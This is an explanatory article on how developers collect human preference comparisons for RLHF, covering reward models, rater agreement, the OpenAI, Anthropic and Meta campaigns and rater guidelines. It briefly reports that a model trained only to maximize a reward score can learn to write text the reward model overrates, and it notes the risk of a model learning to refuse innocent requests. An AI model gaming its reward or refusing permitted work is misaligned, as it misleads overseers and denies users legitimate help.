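# How Human Preference Data Is Collected for Training AI Assistants

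## How human comparisons become a training signal

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about a language model's answers. The most common record is a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to make these judgments and use the results to change how the assistant behaves.

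Developers use human judgments after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. According to Fortune (2022), if a user asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well produce more phrases of the same kind instead of an explanation. Post-training is everything developers do to turn such a model into a usable assistant. The people who judge its answers are raters, though many sources call them annotators or labelers.

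### Why developers ask for comparisons

For some tasks, a developer can write a formula for a good answer and train the model to score highly on it. A program can check the result of a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, without a human rater. But most of what people ask an assistant to do has no such test. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced the company's InstructGPT models, described the problems it addressed as "complex and subjective" and said that simple automatic metrics could not adequately measure them.

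Developers also collect answers written by raters, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate, but a rater can often recognize a good answer without being able to write one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a core intuition behind the method. It is not a measured result, although the InstructGPT work offers some indirect support. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 trained on demonstrations alone with one trained on demonstrations plus comparisons. Raters preferred the version with comparisons about 73% of the time. That version had also gone through an extra stage of training on more prompts, so the result shows that comparisons add something to demonstrations but not that judging is easier than writing.

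A comparison is only ever relative. Both answers may be wrong, and the rater still picks the less bad one.

### One item, from prompt to reward model

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows the kind of choice a rater faces. He gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT the same prompt, "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". Poem A rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. Suppose a rater prefers A.

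Raters enter their choice on a scale. Some scales have five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle; others have an even number of points, which rules out ties. The distance from the middle records how much better the rater finds the preferred answer, known as preference strength. Most developers train only on which answer won. Raters may also rank more than two answers at once, and each ranking yields several pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

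In a real campaign, both poems would normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, not from two rival products. Judgments of such answers are called on-policy data. Developers want this data because each model family has its own writing habits, so judgments of another model's faults may be of little use in improving their own.

The pair then goes into the training set of a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which picks the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The reward model processes the prompt with poem A and outputs a score, then does the same for poem B.

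### The Bradley-Terry formula

A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these two numbers to the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If poem A scores 1 point above poem B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters choose A. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

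Training works backwards from choices to scores. At the start the scores are close to arbitrary, say 0.2 for poem A and 0.7 for poem B. The formula then gives the rater's actual choice, poem A, a probability of only 38%. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.97. If an adjustment moves the scores to 1.1 and 0.1, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, identifies this procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between scores. With one rater per pair, nobody observes the 73% directly, so the reward model has to estimate it from many similar pairs.

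Because only differences between scores enter the formula, adding 5 points to every score would not change any predictions, and a single score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it did not train on and on the behavior it produces, rather than treating its scores as absolute measures of quality. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups, close to the rate at which those raters agreed with each other, and 69.6% of the choices made by raters outside those groups.

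The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. In his lecture, Lambert adds that preferences drift over time and depend on how the question is framed, and that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. However, a reward model learns whatever consistently sways raters, including things the developer never meant to ask about. If raters tend to prefer rhymed or long answers, for example, those answers score higher.

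In theory, close calls are the most valuable pairs to have raters compare. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that response A wins. This comes to 0.25 for a toss-up and less than 0.05 for a pair that goes one way 95% of the time. But careless clicking also produces even splits, so a pair can score high on this formula because raters were inattentive rather than because the responses were evenly matched.

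### From scores to a changed assistant

The remaining step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score answers that no human had rated. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for straying too far from the starting model, because an assistant trained only to maximize the score can learn to write text that the reward model overrates.

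One rater's preference for a rhymed poem about a goldfish has a tiny effect on the assistant. If thousands of raters prefer rhymed poems, the assistant writes more of them.

Raters preferred the finished InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full GPT-3. These raters were judging a model that OpenAI had trained to please raters, but Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with people who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

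Some methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. DPO needs the same comparisons, so the difference matters little for data collection. In many projects, a language model now takes the rater's place, a practice called AI feedback.

### How to measure agreement between raters

Since a comparison has no answer key, developers and researchers often check the labels by giving the same items to two raters. The agreement rate is the share of items on which both give the same label. Take 100 pairs of answers, with A as the answer on the left of the screen:

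| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 30 = 75 items, so the agreement rate is 0.75. Part of that would happen without any reading. If rater 1 chose A at random 60% of the time and rater 2 did so 55% of the time, both would land on A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both on B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters fill:

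kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A kappa of 0.49 counts as "moderate" on a widely quoted scale, but the scale's cut-offs are a convention not based on evidence.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5% of answers as harmful and agree on 91% of items. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so kappa is only about 0.05. An agreement rate can therefore be very misleading when it is reported without the frequency of each label.

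Raters can agree on a wrong label, for example because both favor the longer answer. Agreement is also not always the right goal. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who stand in for the developer, raters who supply evidence about facts or public opinion, and raters who have their own say as representatives of the public. Agreement makes sense as a test for raters who stand in for the developer or report on facts. But when raters represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the developer meant to collect, and a check that removes it damages the data.

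### The stages and parties of a campaign

A campaign is one organized effort to collect human judgments for a model or dataset. Details vary a great deal, but most campaigns go through the same stages:

1. Hire: recruit raters, often with a screening test.
2. Instruct: give them guidelines, the written instructions on how to judge, and let them practice.
3. Choose prompts: take them from users, have raters write them, or both.
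4. Generate answers: sample two or more answers per prompt from one or several models.
5. Label: raters compare the answers and sometimes add scores or comments.
6. Check: measure agreement, review samples, or mix in gold items, which are test items with a known answer.
7. Train: fit the reward model and adjust the assistant.
8. Repeat: generate new answers with the improved model and collect again.

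Collecting preference data involves up to four parties. The developer pays for the data and trains the model. A vendor recruits and manages raters for the developer, and a platform is the website where raters find or do the work. The raters judge the responses. One company may fill two of these roles, and some developers hire raters themselves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor.

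The division of labor between developer and vendor affects the data. According to Lambert, the two sign a contract and then agree on the instructions, after which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical small contract. Teams use the first batches to settle what the developer wants, and discard more of them than of later ones. Vendors book raters for subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance, so a developer whose model changes in the meantime cannot simply postpone the work, and may pay for judgments of answers that its current model would no longer give.

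It also means that several groups influence the result. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its procedure tied the model to the preferences of its raters and of the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from its customers. It also acknowledged that this did not guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Developers publish little about how they collect preference data today. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies an average disclosure score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the index had changed its indicators and added companies. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and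 reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

Much of the evidence is therefore indirect. Developers' reports describe real campaigns selectively, and Coyne observes that they often give only partial reasons for their choices, or none. Published and leaked guidelines show what a developer told its raters to do, though the raters may not have done it. Researchers run controlled experiments on question formats and interfaces, usually with their own raters and at a smaller scale. Studies that repeat the same judgment measure consistency. Audits find errors in released datasets, which may differ from the data that leading companies hold. Workers' testimony covers pay and working conditions that company reports tend to leave out, but it comes only from workers willing and able to speak. Other studies compare raters from different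 countries. Experiments that change the training data and observe the effect on the model come closest to showing cause and effect.

Outsiders can rarely follow a data collection campaign from start to finish. OpenAI published the InstructGPT guidelines in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered the copy now in circulation. He describes the path from instructions to labels to the finished model's behavior as largely unaudited.

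## Collection campaigns as their developers describe them

The fullest public accounts of how companies collect preference data were published by developers in 2022 and 2023. They describe OpenAI's campaign for InstructGPT, Anthropic's for an early assistant, and Meta's for Llama 2. The models were far weaker than current assistants, but later reports contain much less about hiring and scheduling, so most of what outsiders know still comes from these three accounts.

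A developer knows which platforms it hired from, what score a candidate needed and how many comparisons arrived in a given week, and its own report is usually the only source for these details. It is seldom clear from these reports whether the hiring rules led to better data, because developers rarely tested their rules against an alternative. Some of the most credible passages are unflattering admissions, such as Anthropic's remark that its researchers and raters often disagreed.

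### OpenAI's screening test

InstructGPT's raters had to handle a much wider range of requests than raters in earlier projects, which had mostly dealt with summaries, and some of the requests touched on controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. They gave candidates from Upwork and Scale AI a screening test with four parts:

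1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had marked the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the result with their own labels.
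3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a small set of delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI asked the last question because it wanted a team that could recognize offensive material across many groups, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic criteria. It relied instead on candidates' own accounts of what they felt able to judge.

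OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice by their own judgment, using anonymized records.

Two of the four parts reward agreement with OpenAI's staff. That makes sense for raters meant to stand in for the developer, but it fits poorly with the aim of reflecting different groups. A candidate was unlikely to get the job if their background led them to rank answers differently from the researchers more than a quarter of the time.

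It is also unclear how much the screening test mattered. OpenAI did not screen the separate group that only evaluated the finished models, yet that group's preferences were close to the training team's, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the training team did. So the screening does not seem to explain why raters liked the model. But OpenAI never trained a model on the unscreened group's judgments, so nobody knows whether skipping the test would have produced a worse assistant.

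### A small team in daily contact

OpenAI deliberately kept the team at about 40 people because, Ouyang and colleagues explain, researchers can communicate more closely with a small group of contractors who do the task full-time. New raters went through onboarding, received written guidelines for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues had worked closely with their raters in the same way in 2020, when OpenAI trained models to summarize text.

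Close contact helps raters understand what the developer wants. It also means the researchers' opinions enter the data twice, through the guidelines and through their answers to raters' questions about difficult cases.

The raters wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. With four to nine answers per prompt, the rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before subtracting ties, which OpenAI discarded. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. The data therefore show little about where raters would have disagreed, which Ouyang and colleagues list among the project's limitations.

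Most of the ranked answers came from models that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. Only some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so collection and retraining did not form a tight cycle. Early and late labels also do not follow exactly the same rules, because OpenAI revised its guidelines and the questions on the rating form during the project.

### What 19 survey answers reveal

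OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them, roughly half the team, replied. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the published percentages are less precise than they look.

The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The group was more international than one might expect of a team judging almost entirely English text for an American company. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, seven of them a master's, and none had a doctorate. Men and women were about equally represented.

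Ouyang and colleagues say the raters come mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, only seven of the 18 do, or 11 if the four Bangladeshis are counted, though Bangladesh is in South Asia. The slip may come from the form's list of ethnicities, which as published includes "Southeast Asian" and "East Asian" but not "South Asian", so Bangladeshi and Indian raters may have picked the nearest option. Some raters may also live outside their country of nationality.

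A larger problem is that the survey counts each rater once, whether they worked full-time for months or did a few tasks and left. OpenAI's figures therefore describe about half of the people hired, but not who produced most of the labels.

The same 19 raters also answered questions about the job. All were glad to have done it, 17 felt fairly paid, and six found the task repetitive. Anonymity makes these answers somewhat more credible, but the employer was asking the questions, and people who disliked the work had less reason to reply.

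### Anthropic's choice: judge the writing, not the labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic campaign in which raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Raters did not have to pass a test of labeling skill to take part. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

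Anthropic began its campaign on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for a fee per task. It invited only workers in the United States with a "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. It excluded the general and international pools after trying them and finding their data considerably worse, a judgment based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

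Anthropic selected workers after they had started working. The researchers first identified the most productive workers, about 20 of whom had produced roughly 80% of the data. They then read these workers' conversations to judge how sophisticated and varied they were. Those who did well joined a list of "select" workers whom Anthropic kept throughout the project, and it banned a small number whose data were very poor. It also hired people through Upwork, with similarly light vetting. The final select group had about 30 members, around half from MTurk and half from Upwork. Other MTurk workers continued to take part less regularly, mainly in red-teaming, where the rater tries to provoke a harmful reply.

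This approach relied on the conjecture that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model are also better at judging its answers. The conjecture is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it. When its researchers later labeled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. They also suspect that this sample was harder than the rest of the data. The agreement rate does not support the conjecture or rule it out.

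### Why Anthropic gave up on measuring label quality

Anthropic selected raters by their writing partly because gold items and repeated labeling were a poor fit. Both methods need a fixed set of items, and Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts and steered their own conversations.

Anthropic tried to evaluate raters by having them review one another's conversations, but the resulting agreement scores were misleading. As conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to judge which of two replies was better, so raters who often chose difficult topics tended to get lower scores. Ranking raters by agreement would have penalized some of the most ambitious ones. The models also kept changing, which made the scores hard to compare over time.

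The researchers then considered scoring people on how well they reviewed others' work instead of judging their own conversations. These scores did not match the researchers' impressions of the same people's conversations. Anthropic concluded that the scores were bad, but the impressions were also untested, so the mismatch does not prove which was wrong.

Bai and colleagues note that they got their 2022 results without sophisticated quality controls. Raters clearly preferred the trained models to the one Anthropic had started with, though better controls might still have improved the results.

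### A crowd of about 20 people

The two platforms paid differently, and this affected whose preferences ended up in the data. Upwork raters earned an hourly rate, but MTurk raters earned a fee per task, which rewarded quicker conversations. MTurk raters also opted in to more work. The select group was split about evenly between the platforms, but its MTurk raters usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, or four to six times as many per person as its Upwork raters.

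Anthropic had hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people is a small group, and the payment method gave the most weight to the fastest among them. Any developer that reports only how many raters it hired could have a similar imbalance that readers can't see.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept in close contact with its select raters. It talked with them every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, where it announced tasks and discussed difficult cases, and the raters reported bugs and other problems. When they pointed out that one type of model took longer to reply, Anthropic raised the fee for those tasks.

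### Collecting in stages

Anthropic collected its data in three stages, each with a stronger model on the other side of the conversation:

| Dataset | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An assistant not yet trained on this feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of assistant, with a reward model picking the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
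| Online | Assistants already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

Together that makes about 162,000 comparisons. Since a conversation typically contained about four, the whole dataset represents some 40,000 conversations.

The online stage lasted about five weeks. Roughly once a week, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant on the newest data, then had raters talk to the new assistant. Anthropic did this to collect judgments of better answers than the first model could produce, because a reward model trained only on comparisons of mediocre answers is less reliable at telling good ones apart.

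Raters liked the resulting models better, but the fresh data may not be the whole reason. Bai and colleagues caution that the pool of raters changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. On the other hand, experienced raters may have drifted towards more unusual conversations, since Anthropic discouraged repetition. The team also ran an experiment that held the size of the dataset fixed, which rules out the amount of data as the explanation but cannot separate the effects of better models from those of better raters.

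### Meta's weekly batches

For Llama 2, a family of openly released chat models from 2023, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons through vendors, almost nine times Anthropic's total. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and more than half of the total came in the final four. According to Meta, the volume grew because more raters joined and existing raters became faster with practice.

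Meta collected comparisons weekly, which kept the data on-policy, as Anthropic's online stage had done. It compared responses from the latest version of the model before training the next one, and went through five successive versions this way.

The schedule also made rating harder. As the assistant improved, the share of pairs in which the rater saw almost no difference rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. The largest batches therefore had the highest share of close calls, and Meta was adding new raters at the same time.

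To get onto the project, raters had to pass four tests:

- **Language.** A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a 90% pass mark on the first part.
- **Sensitive topics and ranking.** A test of 42 questions, on which candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. It included two written answers, which needed 4 out of 5.
- **Quality criteria.** A set of 31 questions on grading and ranking answers. Candidates passed if they matched the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26.
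- **Production writing.** Answers to at least six of 18 prompts, with an average score above 4.

Like OpenAI, Meta looked for people who would judge answers as its own staff did. To pass the third test, a candidate had to agree with Meta's team about 87% of the time. OpenAI's threshold was 75%, but the two tests used different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Meta's language test also favored candidates with polished written English, a different skill from judging an answer's content.

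Meta found that written answers from different vendors and platforms could lead to models of markedly different quality. If so, the choice of vendor is among the most important decisions in a campaign, but Meta did not say which vendors differed or how.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, because a check of 180 examples suggested that the model's answers were often as good as those written by raters. It then moved more of the effort to comparisons. For Llama 3, in 2024, it ran six rounds of post-training and collected new comparisons in each.

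### From general raters to specialists

The early campaigns relied on people who could write clearly and follow guidelines, but some tasks required expertise they didn't have. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip those tasks, though some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Skipping avoids bad labels, but it leaves the reward model with the least training data on questions where users are most likely to need an expert's answer.

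Anthropic asked its raters to reward honest answers but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. A broken link takes a few seconds to find, but an error in a proof or a medical dosage can take an expert much longer, and someone without the training may never notice it.

Developers have responded by hiring people who know the subject. For its openly released HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA used general raters in the United States in 2024 (HelpSteer2) and added specialists in science, programming and languages other than English in 2025 (HelpSteer3).

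OpenAI and Meta could screen candidates by comparing their choices with those of the companies' own researchers. That check doesn't work when a company hires a chemist because nobody on its staff knows enough chemistry, so the company has to rely on credentials or on other chemists.

### What later reports leave out

The most systematic look at later disclosure is *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a working paper last revised in September 2025. It covers six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis searched each family's public documentation for answers to ten questions. One concerns raters: whether the company hired them itself or through a vendor, how it screened and trained them, how many there were, and whether it looked for particular backgrounds.

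Developers were fairly open about the task format, such as whether raters compared answers or edited them. They disclosed little about how they selected and trained raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. Chalkidis is especially concerned about recent reports, and argues that leaving out the collection of human feedback obscures the labor behind the models. Wan and colleagues found similar results in their transparency index.

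The survey may have missed relevant details, because one person did it using only documents, and such details are sometimes buried in the appendix of a hundred-page report. Chalkidis also based the questions partly on the early OpenAI and Anthropic papers, so a company that has since reorganized its work may look secretive for not describing steps it no longer takes.

A developer that does not mention raters in its report may have used few of them, since companies now get many of their comparisons from AI systems. It may equally have employed thousands through vendors and regard the details as a trade secret. Outsiders cannot tell from the report which is true, although the two cases differ greatly in whose judgment shaped the assistant.

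The survey may make the industry look more open than it is. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis had to rely on Anthropic's research papers from 2022 because no other documentation was available. The survey leaves out the French company Mistral because its documents contained almost nothing to examine. Mistral described the human side of post-training for one of its models only by saying that it had used DPO on "a paired feedback dataset".

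## What published and leaked guidelines tell raters

A developer's guidelines show what it wanted from its raters at a particular date. They can include details that company reports leave out, such as whether raters should prefer a complete answer with a small error to a vague but accurate one. The most material is available for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues published long excerpts from its guidelines and explained how the rules changed during the project.

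### What OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to reward

OpenAI asked its raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word mostly through examples:

- Helpful answers do what the user intended, even if the user worded the question badly. They are clear and don't ramble. They don't assume that "football" means the American game, and they don't invent context. A polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the sender is free next weekend, but a letter to Socrates can make things up.
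- Truthful answers are accurate and don't mislead. A summary adds nothing to the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of calling the matter unclear.
- Harmless answers don't injure people, property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. The examples include avoiding abusive language, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

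These aims can conflict, so OpenAI added a rule for trade-offs. By default, raters should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should choose the more helpful one only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is much more helpful.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task is not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks how to bake bread. One answer gives a full recipe but gets a detail of sourdough's history wrong, and the other is accurate but leaves out the oven temperature. The rater should pick the full recipe. If the question were about a medicine, the third condition would fail and the rater should pick the accurate answer, even though it is less complete.

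When two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI told raters to choose the one less likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, it suggested they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Raters decide for themselves under this rule what counts as "much" and "slightly", and the customer assistant test depends on their own taste. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions were clear, 11 of them strongly. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters on the training team agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

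### Opposite priorities for training and evaluation

The trade-off rule comes from the instructions for evaluating the finished models, which are the best-preserved part of the guidelines but did not govern the training labels. While raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But prioritizing these in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that problem for later because risks vary by use and the model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests. They say the model's greatest limitation is perhaps that it usually follows harmful instructions.

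The rules for training labels and evaluation labels usually lead raters to prefer the same answer when a user asks for a bread recipe. They can lead to opposite choices when a request is sensitive, and raters judged about 7% of the prompts in the comparison training set to be sensitive. Anyone who compares the two sets of labels has to take this into account.

Early in the project, OpenAI also had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped this question because answering it required too much guesswork about how a customer would use the text. Toxic sentences, for example, might be harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a toxicity filter. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content. Raters can answer these from the text alone, but the narrower questions don't cover harms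 that depend on the situation.

### Anthropic left the terms open

Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and it also collected judgments of the two separately. Bai and colleagues had raters choose the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations.

Raters in either task therefore needed no rule for weighing helpfulness against safety. Anthropic's researchers made that tradeoff later, when they decided how to mix the two datasets for training.

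This approach captures what raters themselves mean by a helpful answer, but it makes their standards hard to examine. OpenAI wrote down InstructGPT's exception for high-stakes areas, so critics can object to it. Anthropic's raters may have applied equally debatable rules that critics cannot see.

### The Model Spec as a guide for raters

In May 2024, OpenAI published the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported at the time that OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in its current form. The announcement is therefore evidence of a plan, but it does not show which instructions raters were given.

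The Model Spec drew on documentation that OpenAI already used. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, infers that the training team had a similar document and probably used it to collect preference data. This is plausible, but the post includes no confirmation from OpenAI.

The Spec illustrates many of its rules with a prompt, an ideal answer and a non-ideal one. If a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, the ideal answer is a refusal. But if the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the ideal answer lists some, and a refusal is the non-ideal one. Examples like these could teach a rater more than a general warning about illegal activity, because they show both when to refuse and when to help.

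OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company uses few such examples and places them near difficult boundaries. It lists OpenAI's employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the people the Spec should help, but not raters. According to OpenAI, the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions, so the company's raters may work from more detailed instructions.

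### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

OpenAI's raters apply its trade-off rule whatever they think of it, while Anthropic's open-ended question lets raters give their own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive labeling and the second descriptive labeling.

Social media moderation is a clear case of the prescriptive approach. In March 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. These moderators judge users' posts, not AI answers, but the length of the guidelines shows how much text a company may need to apply a single policy to disputed cases. Leaked guidelines should be dated carefully, since a company may have changed its rules before they became public.

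Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labeling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
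|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that the group would have reached about 67% by chance.

The third group was given a definition of hate speech and asked to apply it. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave personal opinions did, and the disagreements in both groups were about similar posts. Asking raters to be objective had little effect without detailed guidelines.

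The researchers chose posts that had divided earlier raters two to one, so the low figures do not represent ordinary posts. Raters also gave yes-or-no labels rather than comparing AI answers. The 93.7% figure measures how consistently they applied the guidelines, and they could have applied a poor definition of hate speech consistently too.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they worry about datasets that fall in between, which neither reliably record a range of opinions nor apply one rule. Anthropic's campaign shows how this can happen. Its instructions were close to descriptive, but a proper survey of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Anthropic's raters judged their own conversations, so for most pairs nobody knows how another rater would have chosen.

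### One disputed answer under both approaches

In February 2023, after complaints about political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI published part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, notes that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and quotes an example in which a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels and the assistant should "comply and provide this argument without qualifiers".

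In a hypothetical comparison of two answers to that request, answer A makes only the argument, and answer B makes the same argument and adds a paragraph about climate change. Six of ten raters prefer A and four prefer B.

Under OpenAI's rule, A is correct and four raters made an error. The developer should find out why. The raters may have missed the rule, in which case they need more training. Or they may not have counted a separate paragraph as a "qualifier", in which case the guidelines need to define the term.

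If the developer had asked which answer each rater personally preferred, the same four choices would be evidence that a large minority wants the climate paragraph. A majority vote would hide this, and using A as a gold item would penalize raters for giving the honest opinion the developer requested.

Descriptive labels can still contain mistakes. One of the four raters may have clicked the wrong button, and there is no answer key to check the votes against. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that sound methods can reduce such noise, so more of the remaining disagreement reflects real differences between people. That improves the dataset as a whole, but a developer still can't tell whether a single vote for B was a mistake.

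### Why a developer should listen to its raters

Each of the roles that Coyne distinguishes (standing in for the developer, giving evidence, and holding authority as a representative of the public) requires a different campaign, as the fossil fuel answers illustrate:

| Rater's role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as its staff would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with staff labels and between raters | One label, usually the majority's |
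| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Are the claims about energy costs true? | Compare experts with one another | Usually one label |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Would most people find this answer one-sided? | Neither staff labels nor agreement is a suitable test | Keep the percentages |
| Hold authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Should the assistant add the climate paragraph? | Neither staff labels nor agreement is a suitable test | A fair procedure, such as majority vote |

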